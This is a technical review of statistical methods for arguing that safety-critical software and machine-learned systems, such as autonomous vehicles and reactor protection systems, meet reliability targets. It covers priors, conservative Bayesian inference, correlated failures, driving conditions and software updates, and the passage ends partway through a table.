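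The mathematics doesn't resolve this objection. A small first fleet limits how many people a bad design can hurt before anyone notices, but it doesn't make a bad design less likely, and the developer may discover the problem through an accident. Strigini replies that operators already introduce new systems this way, and that calculating the risk at least lets a regulator refuse it. This reply is fair only if the developer doesn't overstate P, since claiming 0.92 when the evidence supports 0.5 makes the horizon 25 times too long. *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2023) proposes stronger grounds for the main safety claim and a separate "backup" argument that the system would still fail only rarely if that claim were wrong.

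## Where justified prior confidence in a learned system could come from

After n trials without failure, any claim much stronger than the rule of three's bound of 3/n depends on what the assessor believed before the trials. In the vehicle example, 90% prior confidence in the design cut the required driving from 275 million miles to 69 million. Sceptics doubt that anyone can justify such a figure for complex software. Justifying it for a trained network is harder still, because the network's behaviour comes from data rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

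### The sceptics' case

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure the failure rates that aviation requires. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about 1 in 10 billion per hour. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested together would take 114 years. They add that developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies because these systems are expensive.

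The rule of three gives the time that the copies would have to run without any failure to support a claim at 95% confidence:

| Copies on test | Claim of 1 in a billion per hour | Claim of 1 in 10 billion per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 34,200 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 3,420 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 34 years | 342 years |

These targets are not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

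Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten the test enough. Frequent faults turn up first, so each later fix removes a rarer fault and improves the system less. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

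Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that acts rarely but is quick to test. If it handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs per second, so testers can't save time this way.

A Bayesian has a different difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who sees 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running for another million. In their example, the observer must have given it a 46% chance of running for a million hours before the test began. The reason follows from Bayes' rule:

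P(long run is clean, given a clean test) = P(test and long run are both clean) / P(test is clean).

This observer expected the system to pass the test with a probability of about 92%, so dividing by 0.92 raises the belief by a factor of only 1.09. Someone who gave the system even odds of failing the test could double their belief after a pass. But a regulator with such low expectations should not let a vehicle onto public roads, and if expectations are high enough to permit the test, passing it adds little to the belief.

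*Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) gives Airbus flight controls as an example of a very reliable system, since they have apparently never had a critical failure. By 2013 the A320 family had made about 80 million flights of a little under two hours each. But even with those 150 million hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2 in 100 million per hour, which is twenty times the usual target. Regulators also had to certify the aircraft before any of those flights.

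Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question after 20 years and found their basic message still valid. Requirements had since become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail on at most one in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed for Sizewell B's. They also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can show about software. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it, and what is known about similar systems.

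### Why a claim of no faults may be easier to defend

Someone who claims that software fails once in a billion hours seems to concede that it has faults, and must then explain why those faults almost never cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues think it can be more plausible to claim that the software has no faults, if the design is simple enough for its engineers to have got it right. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that good development practice is evidence that software has no faults. Reviews and proofs aim to remove or exclude faults, and engineers can't infer a particular failure rate from the fact that they were done.

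Operation without failures adds little to this belief. When Zhao and colleagues assumed only a prior probability that the system was fault-free and one further statement about p, the worst-case result after a failure-free record was too pessimistic to be useful in practice. Assessors therefore need other evidence, which can come from five main sources.

### A simple safety subsystem

In the vehicle example, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% confidence could come from a safety channel without machine learning. This channel would do something simple, such as bring the vehicle to a safe stop, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. The assessor would then need much less confidence in the network that drives the vehicle.

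The mathematics comes from protection systems with two channels, either of which can shut down a plant. Two complex channels tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so an assessor can't simply multiply their failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that multiplication is valid if one channel is simple enough that it may have no faults:

P(both channels fail on a demand) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel has a fault).

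A conservative estimate for a two-channel system assumes that a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does. If the complex channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the whole system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. Assessors are never certain of either figure, and their doubts add up. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) explains that 95% confidence in each figure gives only 90% confidence in the product.

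The complex channel can be a trained network, because the formula requires only a modest claim about it, which testing can support. The simple channel is harder to justify, because a vehicle's monitor can't simply stop the car at every possible danger. If the monitor has to recognise hazards in camera images, it will probably need a trained network too, and it is then hard to defend a high probability that the monitor has no faults.

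### Formal verification

Engineers can prove mathematically that a program has a property, for example that its processes never block one another. Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with relying on such proofs. The proof may contain an error, and even a correct proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. If a proof is wrong, the true failure rate could be very low or very high.

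In 1993 they hoped that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they did not yet know of any such problem. By 2011 the tools had improved. But nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false, and assessors would need that figure to estimate how likely a new proof is to be right.

It is often unclear what to prove about a trained network. Engineers can state formally that a controller never brakes harder than a certain limit, and can check the logic that switches to the fallback channel, but they have no formal definition of a pedestrian in a camera image. Verification can therefore justify confidence in the conventional software around a network and in some narrow properties of the network itself, but not in its ability to recognise what is on the road.

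### Simulation

By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times the distance its vehicles had driven on public roads. Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The main doubts are then about the simulator and the program that checks whether each simulated run succeeded.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a simulator is faithful, and that if it isn't, the simulated miles are no evidence about real driving. Ten billion simulated miles without a death would put the bound on the death rate at 3 per 10 billion miles, far below the human rate. But the simulation alone can't guarantee more than 90% confidence in that bound, and simulating another 90 billion miles wouldn't raise that limit. Raising it would require evidence about the simulator, such as a comparison of its predictions with real driving.

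The same number of simulated miles justifies less confidence in a network that works with camera images than in a conventional controller that works with speeds and distances, unless engineers have tested the simulator's images as carefully as its physics. Accurate speeds and distances are enough to test the controller, but the network needs realistic images and may respond to details that nobody thought to reproduce.

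### Quality of development

Safety standards prescribe stricter working methods for more critical software. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508, a widely used standard of this kind, still could not agree on how reliable a compliant system is. The aviation guidance of the early 1990s set no numerical requirements for software errors because its drafters did not trust the available methods enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that likewise offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as the rate at which testers find defects.

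Under British nuclear guidelines, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, however well it was developed. A plant that needed greater reliability had to have a separate safety mechanism.

Guidance for learned systems is newer. Salako and Muhammad list ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts the safety standards for road vehicles to AI components. Compliance may well make a network safer, but assessors have little experience of how often networks developed this way turn out to be safe, so they can't convert compliance into a prior confidence such as 90%.

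### The history of similar systems

A developer with a good track record can argue that its next product will probably be good too. Littlewood and Strigini applied the rule of succession to this argument. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, the next attempt has a 92% chance of success under this rule. A 99% chance requires 98 successes without a failure.

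In practice, an assessor knows only that earlier products have not failed so far, and some may still contain faults. The 2018 model by Zhao and colleagues allows for this. In it, a development process produces fault-free products with some unknown frequency, and the failure-free records of earlier products are evidence about that frequency. In a simplified example, every faulty product fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. The assessor starts out 95% confident that at least 90% of products are fault-free, and 90% confident that at least 99% are.

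| Clean records of earlier products | Doubt that at least 90% are fault-free | Doubt that at least 99% are fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% |
| 10 products, 10,000 demands each | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 10 products, 1 million demands each | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 50 products, 10,000 demands each | 0.05% | 5.3% |

A faulty product would almost certainly fail within 10,000 demands, so running the same ten products for longer adds nothing. Running more products helps a great deal, but Zhao and colleagues consider it unlikely that 50 similar products would exist in practice.

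The result is less encouraging when faulty products may fail at any rate. A process whose products all have very rare faults would also leave a string of clean records, so clean records can even increase the assessor's doubt that a product is fault-free. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a negotiation over 50 earlier products, in which a nuclear operator starts with 5% doubt and the regulator with 10%. If both accept that at most about 1% of products could have a fault and still pass the test, their doubts fall to 0.05% and 0.12%. If the regulator thinks that nearly 10% could, the regulator's doubt rises slightly, to 11%, and the two sides are left disagreeing about faults too rare for the records to reveal.

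The earlier products also have to be similar to the new one. Zhao and colleagues find the similarity most convincing in a product line that the same team developed with the same methods under similar conditions. Trained networks fit this description poorly. Ten thousand vehicles that run the same network count as one product, because they share its faults. Successive networks from one company could count separately, but developers tend to change the data, size or design between them, and each change weakens the argument that the new network is similar to the old ones.

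Several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini expected the improvement to fall well short of what the strictest targets require.

### Attempts to put numbers on AI safety cases

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in safety cases for the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases and systematically looking for reasons to doubt them. Their example safety case argues that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks.

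Barrett and colleagues calculated the confidence needed for a small fragment of a case, with seven parts that all have to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, an assessor has to be 99.3% confident in each part, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. By the same reasoning, a case with 100 parts would require 99.95% confidence in each. They expect even 99.3% to be very hard to justify, especially for judgements about future events. Several independent arguments for the same claim might ease the requirement.

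Barrett and colleagues estimated the individual probabilities by having language models stand in for a panel of human experts. Other people can repeat this procedure and inspect the reasoning, but the estimates may still be wrong. Standards for cars and aircraft specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves when they have done enough. They still recommend assessing confidence, because searching for doubts improves the safety case even if the final number is hard to defend.

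*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether the people who approve a system understand the argument for its safety. Decision-makers would have to show that they can explain the argument, use it to make predictions, and challenge it. The team has designed tests of these abilities but has not yet tried them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a fictional robot maker wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but AI developers don't currently provide one to customers, which leaves the company little basis for a prior of its own.

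### If the assessor's 90% should have been 50%

An inflated prior also weakens the bound that a fixed record supports. After 69 million miles without a death, conservative Bayesian inference gives these upper limits on the vehicle's death rate at 95% confidence:

| Justified prior confidence that the target is met | Upper limit on the death rate, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 times |
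| 80% | 2.1 times |
| 70% | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 3.9 times |
| 10% | 6.8 times |
| Counting alone | 4.0 times |

With 50% prior confidence, the record shows only that the vehicle is no more than about four times as dangerous as human drivers, which is hardly better than counting alone. Showing that it is at least as safe as they are would take another 204 million miles without a death, or about nine years of driving for the RAND study's fleet of 100 cars. Most of the loss comes from the first part of the error in prior confidence, since a fall from 90% to 80% already doubles the upper limit on the death rate.

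### What a track record could settle

Some engineers reject probabilities for design faults altogether. They think demanding them wastes resources and tempts people to delude themselves. Others accept that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, and conclude that regulators are right to certify software based on good practice. Littlewood and Strigini reply that any dispute over which practices are good enough is about how often the approved systems will have accidents, which is a question of probability. They also consider it useful to know if the calculation shows that confidence before deployment is low.

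The remaining disagreement is over whether a figure such as 90% can be more than an opinion. Zhao and colleagues would start by asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks proved free of safety faults after long operation. They would then lower that figure somewhat to allow for poor data. The sceptics' strongest reply is that hardly anyone has collected the data. In workshop slides, Strigini (2023) called for a study of such data to learn how far to doubt different kinds of safety claims about different kinds of system.

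Even a short list of past assessments would help. Suppose assessors had given ten systems a 90% chance of meeting their targets, and the outcomes were now known. If 90% was the right figure, there would be a 93% chance that at least eight of the ten had met their targets. If the right figure was 50%, that chance would be only 5%. Stronger claims need a longer list. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 past claims, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 100 such claims is wrong.

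The outcomes can take a long time to learn. Confirming by counting deaths alone that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. A vehicle as dangerous as human drivers would probably have a fatal crash within a few hundred million miles, so regulators could identify overconfident assessors long before they could confirm that the others were right.

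## Whether trials are independent and conditions constant

Even with a well-justified prior, the inference can be wrong if the model of the trials is wrong. The calculations so far use (1 − p)^n, which assumes i.i.d. trials. This assumption is reasonable for a reactor protection system but doubtful for a car, which drives one mile straight after another, usually on the same road and in the same weather.

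### Why failures come in runs

Software fails on particular inputs, and similar inputs tend to follow one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the inputs that cause failure as a region that the system's surroundings can lead it into. The next few inputs are then probably in the region too. A first failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make further failures more likely. Examples in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) include an aircraft that meets worsening turbulence and an automated vehicle that makes several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change. The monitor inside such a vehicle often makes consecutive decisions about almost the same scene, and Salako and Muhammad accept that treating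 those decisions as independent is at best an approximation.

When failures cluster, long stretches without failure become more likely. Suppose a system fails on 1,000 of every million trials. If the failures are scattered, a stretch of 10,000 trials will almost certainly contain some. If they come in ten blocks of 100, about nine in ten such stretches will contain none. The long-run failure rate is the same in both cases, but 10,000 trials without a failure are strong evidence against that rate only if failures are scattered.

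### A model with one more unknown

Salako and Zhao use a model that Klotz published in 1973. It has two unknowns: p, the overall failure probability, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. Runs of failures must begin as often as they end, so the chance t that a failure follows a success has to satisfy (1 − p)t = p(1 − λ). This gives

t = (1 − λ)p / (1 − p).

The system passes the first trial with probability 1 − p and each later one with probability 1 − t, so the chance of n trials without a failure is

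(1 − p)(1 − t)^(n−1).

When λ equals p, a failure does not make another failure more likely on the next trial, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. When λ is 1, t is zero and the chance of a clean record is 1 − p, however long the test lasts. The table shows the chance of a clean record for values of λ between p and 1, for a system that fails on 1 in 1,000 trials.

| λ | Average length of a run of failures | Chance of 10,000 clean trials |
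|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 0.0045% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 36.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90.4% |
| 1 | unlimited | 99.9% |

An assessor who knew λ could correct for it. If failures come in runs of ten on average, 10,000 clean trials provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones, and the 95% bound on p rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 30 in 10,000. More trials would still lower the bound. But a record without failures contains no information about how long a failure would last, so the assessor can't estimate λ from it.

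The record does limit t, because each trial that follows a success is a new chance for a failure to begin. Whatever λ is, 10,000 clean trials give a 95% upper bound on t of about 3 in 10,000. If operation continues unbroken, the chance of m more clean trials is (1 − t)^m, which depends on λ only through t. In this model, clustering therefore weakens claims about the long-run failure rate much more than forecasts of the time until the first failure. At λ = 1, for example, a system that has passed one trial will never fail, even if p is large.

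That is little comfort in practice, because the reasons for suspecting a λ near 1 often apply only to the test. Salako and Zhao mention tests that happen to be easy and a checking program that fails to detect failures. Either could produce an unbroken run of apparent successes that ends as soon as the system enters real use.

### What a small doubt does to the reactor example

Salako and Zhao examine how much doubt about independence matters for a reactor protection system that should fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, a target from the Sizewell B assessment. They imagine three assessors whose priors all have an expected failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Before testing, the assessors are 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets the target. Each assigns a 5% probability to failures clustering and a 5% probability to failures tending to alternate with successes. Conservative Bayesian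 inference (CBI) then gives each assessor's worst-case posterior confidence that the system meets the target.

The table applies their formula to the assessor who starts at 63%, and adds a case with only 1% doubt about clustering.

| Clean demands | Independence certain | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 86.5% | 84.8% | 78.8% |
| 20,000 | 95.0% | 92.3% | 82.6% |
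| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 90.1% | 64.5% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 49.8% | 16.5% |

With 5% doubt, confidence peaks at about 83% after some 22,000 demands and then falls, even though the system never fails. A system whose trials are independent is likely to pass a million demands only if p is around 1 in a million or less, which had a prior probability of about 1%. A system with λ = 1 and p just above the target would almost certainly pass them, and its probability under the worst-case prior is 5%. After a million demands without failure, the second explanation is therefore about five times as probable as the first.

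Salako and Zhao prove that worst-case confidence eventually falls to zero if the assessor has any doubt of this kind and a continuous prior for p. The doubt about alternating failures has almost no effect, because even if a failure is never followed by another, t is p/(1 − p), which is almost equal to p when p is small.

The decline depends on allowing λ to be exactly 1, an extreme form of dependence. Many assessors who doubt independence probably have short runs of failures in mind. If the assessor with 5% doubt could rule out any λ above 0.9, the million clean demands would provide at least as much evidence as 100,000 independent ones, and the worst-case confidence would be above 99.9% instead of 16.5%. It is therefore much more important to exclude nearly perfect dependence than to prove exact independence. Assessors should, for example, check that the tests are varied and that the checking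 program works.

### When the system may have no faults

The later paper by Salako and Zhao replaces the complete prior for p with a few beliefs about it, and also considers a reactor system simple enough to be free of faults. If the assessor gives fault-freeness a prior probability θ and has a doubt φ that failures cluster, the worst-case confidence in a bound b no longer falls to zero. It rises towards

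θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ).

In their example, θ is 70%, so a 5% doubt about clustering would limit confidence to 93.3%, and reaching 99% would require a doubt below about 0.7%. A fault-free system and one with λ = 1 both keep producing successes, so beyond a certain point further tests don't help distinguish them.

If the assessor rules out the possibility that the system is fault-free, a much smaller doubt about independence can be decisive. In one example, the assessor's prior belief is that p is probably at most 1 in 100,000, and the system passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are certainly independent, the worst-case 99% bound is 4.7 in 100,000. With a 0.35% doubt about clustering, Salako and Zhao put the bound at 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher. The bound rises so much because loosening it adds little confidence when λ is 1. A system with p at 1 in 100 is then only about 1% less likely to pass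 than one with p at 1 in 10,000, so the doubt reduces confidence in a bound of 1 in 100 almost as much as in a bound of 1 in 10,000.

An isolated failure can help the assessor in the long run. If λ were 1, every trial after a failure would also fail, so a success after a failure rules that case out. With enough further successes, worst-case confidence can then approach certainty, provided the assessor's initial belief in the system was strong enough. This takes many more trials than an assessor who was sure of independence and saw no failure would have needed.

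In this model, each outcome depends only on the one before, and the strength of the dependence never changes. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the model can't represent failures that return with bad weather or at certain times of year. They suggest that an assessor who doubts the model try a slightly more general one to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Different roads, different failure rates

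A vehicle's risk per mile depends on where and when it drives. Popov (2025) argues in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that a single failure probability hides this variation. A developer could collect most of its miles on quiet motorways and present them as evidence about driving in general.

The usual formula would still apply to varied roads if chance picked the conditions of each mile separately from a fixed mix. Every mile would then have the same failure probability, the average over the mix, and the trials would be i.i.d. The formula gives misleading results when the mix in testing differs from the mix in later use. Popov thinks this is likely early in deployment, before a large fleet has settled into a stable pattern.

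Popov's model divides the permitted driving conditions into several kinds. If kind i makes up a share w_i of all miles and has an accident probability p_i per mile, the overall probability is

p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_k p_k.

The assessor states a prior for each p_i and for the shares w_i. Miller and colleagues had also divided a program's inputs into groups, but they treated the shares as known. In Popov's model, miles of kind i driven without failure lower the estimate of p_i. They also raise the estimate of w_i, because the assessor takes them as evidence of where the vehicles drive.

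In Popov's main example, five cars drive 100 miles each without an accident. The prior for the shares counts as much as 100 miles of earlier driving, so the new data largely override it. The accident rates are invented and far higher than those of real vehicles.

| Condition | Share before | Accidents per 1,000 miles before | Clean miles driven | Share after | Accidents per 1,000 miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
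| 1 | 10% | 6.6 | 127 | 22.8% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5 | 123 | 22.2% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.3 | 109 | 24.8% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.0 | 76 | 17.7% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5 | 65 | 12.5% | 2.1 |
| All | 100% | 2.29 | 500 | 100% | 2.45 |

The expected accident rate falls in every condition, but the overall expected rate rises by 7%, entirely because the assessor now expects the cars to drive more in the most dangerous condition. The assessor had expected them to spend a tenth of their miles there, but they spent a quarter. If the assessor had kept the original estimate of how miles are divided among conditions, the overall rate would have fallen to 1.95 per 1,000 miles. The accident-free driving is still favorable evidence about the cars' safety.

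That estimate makes sense if the 500 miles are a fair sample of future use, but not if engineers deliberately chose difficult roads, and it can be dangerous if they chose easy ones. Had the cars driven all 500 miles in condition 3, the same method would have cut the expected rate from 2.29 to 1.19 per 1,000 miles, mostly because the estimated share of future driving in that condition would have been 90%. With the original shares, the rate would have fallen only to 2.16. An assessor should therefore take the accident rates from the test, but the share of driving in each condition from evidence about future use.

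The averages also hide differences between individual cars. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes pooling data from all the cars on accident rates in each condition, while keeping a separate record of where each car drives. In the example above, one car drove 45 of its 100 miles in condition 1 and another drove only 7. With the pooled rates, the expected accident rate is about 2.6 per 1,000 miles for the first car and 1.9 for the second. A manufacturer could use these estimates to warn the owners of cars that mostly drive in dangerous conditions, without recalling the whole fleet.

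### Whether conservative inference is conservative enough

Popov also used the example to test CBI. After the 500 clean miles, the multivariate model gives 76.3% confidence that the overall rate is below 3 accidents per 1,000 miles. CBI gives 92.6%, and an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a complete prior and a single p gives 91.2%. Popov concludes that CBI does not guarantee a conservative answer. After two accidents in 500 miles, CBI is instead too conservative, giving only 0.003% confidence that the rate is below 2 per 1,000, compared with 34% in the multivariate model.

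Popov's figure of 92.6% can't be the worst case, because the complete prior fits the same stated beliefs and gives only 91.2%. The prior gives an 82.1% probability to rates up to 3 per 1,000. Popov's figure places all of that probability at 1 per 1,000, although the prior gives only 2.8% to rates that low. The worst case places it at 3 per 1,000, where the failure-free miles leave the confidence at 82.1%. This is still higher than the multivariate model's 76.3%, so the main criticism still holds.

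Salako and Muhammad reply that the result would have been conservative if the calculation had included the driving conditions. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it confirms Popov's warning to practitioners, because a pessimistic prior can't make up for a calculation that doesn't distinguish between roads.

Popov's model also makes the questionable assumption that accident rates in different conditions are unrelated, so a million accident-free miles in dry weather would not change the estimated rate in rain. A single-p model instead counts every mile equally as evidence about every condition. Popov accepts that the truth may lie between the two, since one software fault can cause accidents in several conditions. Assessors would then have to judge how much of the evidence from one condition applies to another. Popov found no public data detailed enough to try the method on real vehicles.

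### Records that do not separate kinds of failure

The logs that Salako and Muhammad study do not separate the vehicle monitor's false alarms from its missed hazards. This distinction can matter as much as detail about the roads, but it makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, because there are no failures to classify. In that case, all their methods require the same number of decisions without failure.

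A single failure changes this. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor fails on at most about 1 in 9 billion decisions, and sure that each kind of failure has a probability of at least 1 in a million billion. The monitor makes about 900 billion decisions without a failure, enough for 95% confidence in a bound slightly above the target, and then fails once. An assessor who ignores the kind of failure needs about 10 billion more failure-free decisions to return to 95% confidence. One who takes it into account needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many.

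Both assessors use the worst-case prior for the evidence they have. Their results differ because a monitor that meets the target might have almost no false alarms, so that nearly all its rare failures are missed hazards. For such a monitor, a false alarm would be about 100,000 times less probable than a failure of either kind, so if the failure in the log was a false alarm, it is strong evidence that the monitor doesn't meet the target. An assessor who counts failures without distinguishing the two kinds can't consider this possibility, so regains confidence far too easily.

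If the assessor knows only that the total failure probability is above zero, with no lower limit for each kind of failure, then no number of further successes is enough. A monitor that met the target might never raise a false alarm, in which case a single false alarm would prove that the monitor being assessed doesn't meet the target.

The targets in this example are illustrative, and the huge numbers depend on the assumed lower limits. Salako and Muhammad offer a safe way to use an incomplete log, which is to calculate the worst case for every combination of failure kinds that fits the log and report the lowest result. That result may be too low to be useful, but it shows how valuable a better log would be.

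### Which doubts more data can resolve

More driving of the same kind reduces doubt about how often failures begin and about accident rates in the conditions the vehicles meet. Reducing doubt about clustering requires a different test design. At λ = 1, 10,000 trials in one unbroken run count as only one independent trial. If the testers divide the trials into 100 runs and start each run afresh in newly chosen conditions, the trials count as at least 100 independent ones, which lowers the 95% bound on p to 3%. If a reactor system truly resets before every demand, all 10,000 trials count as independent.

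Restarting the system doesn't help if the checking program overlooks failures, because every run uses the same program. The testers would have to give the checking program known failures and see whether it catches them. If details are missing from old logs, engineers may be able to reconstruct some of them from video or sensor data.

No record of past driving can show where the vehicles will drive next. The operator partly decides this and can remove some of the doubt by keeping the fleet to the same mix of roads and weather it has already driven in.

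## Whether a record survives a software update or a change of place

An operator can keep a fleet on the same roads, but few leave its software unchanged for long. IEC 61508, the safety standard, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Under that rule, every retrained network starts again with zero trials. If mileage is the only evidence, each version needs 275 million miles without a failure. A fleet that gets new software every three months would need about 5,000 cars driving day and night to cover that distance before the next update.

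In practice, developers add up miles from different places and software versions. Waymo reports one total of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 across all its cities and many software releases. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, combines Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles into a single rate of 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, based on 7.14 million miles.

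In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) call the standard's rule "too Draconian". A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less than before. Some regulators already reason this way. In the United States, a new medical device can be approved if it is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the old one. However, an assessor can't determine from either phrase how much of the old record to count.

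### Two failure rates and a belief that links them

Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to this problem in their 2020 paper on vehicles. The old and new versions each have an unknown death rate per mile. The assessor has confidence θ that the old version meets its target ε, and confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old. The assessor then evaluates the claim that the new version's death rate is below a bound b, here the human rate. The same mathematics applies when a vehicle moves from one city to another.

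The worst-case prior puts all the probability on three possibilities:

- Both versions exactly meet the target. This has probability θ + φ − 1.
- Both versions are just above the human rate. This has probability 1 − θ.
- The old version is almost perfect and the new one is just above the human rate. This has probability 1 − φ.

If the old version has driven n miles without a death and the new one m miles, the worst-case confidence in the new version is G / (G + H), where

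G = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n+m)

H = (1 − θ)(1 − b)^(n+m) + (1 − φ)(1 − b)^m.

This treats the almost perfect version as one that never fails. If φ is no more than 1 − θ, the worst-case confidence is zero.

In the vehicle example, θ is 90% and the target is a hundredth of the human rate. The table gives how many miles the new version must drive without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

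| Clean miles with the old version | φ = 100% | φ = 99% | φ = 95% | φ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 million | 79 million | 112 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | none | 19 million | 73 million | 177 million |
| 1 billion | none | none | 20 million | 167 million |
| 10 billion | none | none | 111 million | 258 million |
| 20 billion | none | 59 million | 212 million | 359 million |

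If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, miles driven by either version count equally, and the 69 million that were enough for the old version are enough for the new one. A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the requirement. With a doubt of 20%, the new version needs 177 million miles (Zhao and colleagues give around 170 million), and the old record saves only 17 million.

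The update needs more driving than the original did, even though it is probably an improvement. The original needed 69 million miles because the assessor had 90% confidence in its design. The assessor has only compared the new version with the old one, so the 10% doubt about the old version and the 20% doubt about the update add up, leaving 70% confidence in the new version. An assessor who can defend 90% confidence in the new design directly needs only 69 million new miles, even without the old record. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the two calculations, but warn against simply discarding knowledge of the old version.

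### Why a very long record can count against the update

With φ at 80%, the distance the new version must drive falls to a minimum of 161 million miles when the old version has driven about 358 million, and then rises. Up to that point, the old record mostly removes the possibility that both versions are worse than human drivers. After that, it starts to distinguish an old version that meets the target from one that is almost perfect. A vehicle exactly on target has about a one in three chance of driving 10 billion miles without a death, while an almost perfect one is practically certain to do so. More clean miles therefore make an almost perfect old version more likely. The worst-case prior pairs that version with a bad update, so the required distance rises, eventually by one mile for every 99 further clean miles with the old version.

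Zhao and colleagues call this stage "too good to be true". It hardly matters for this vehicle, because the requirement after a billion old miles is still only 6 million above the minimum, but it does show that the assessor has left something out. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to the belief that an excellent old version makes an inadequate new one likely, since experience seldom supports it, but neither θ nor φ rules that belief out.

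### Claims of improvement that sound alike

"We are 95% confident that the new version is no worse" can mean two things. Suppose a company builds the new system from scratch with better methods, and in 95% of past comparisons, systems built this way were at least as good as those built the old way. If the old system turns out to be exceptionally good, the new one may well be worse. Suppose instead that the company keeps the old system and adds an independent safety monitor. The new system can then fail only where the old one would have failed, however good the old one was, and the remaining 5% is the chance of a mistake in the design or the analysis.

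Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call the second claim unconditional improvement. It makes a large difference when the old record is long. Take the vehicle example again, with 90% confidence that each version meets the target, 95% confidence that the new one is no worse, and no miles yet with the new version. Under the weaker claim, Salako and colleagues' formula gives these worst-case results:

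| Clean miles with the old version | Confidence that the new one is as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
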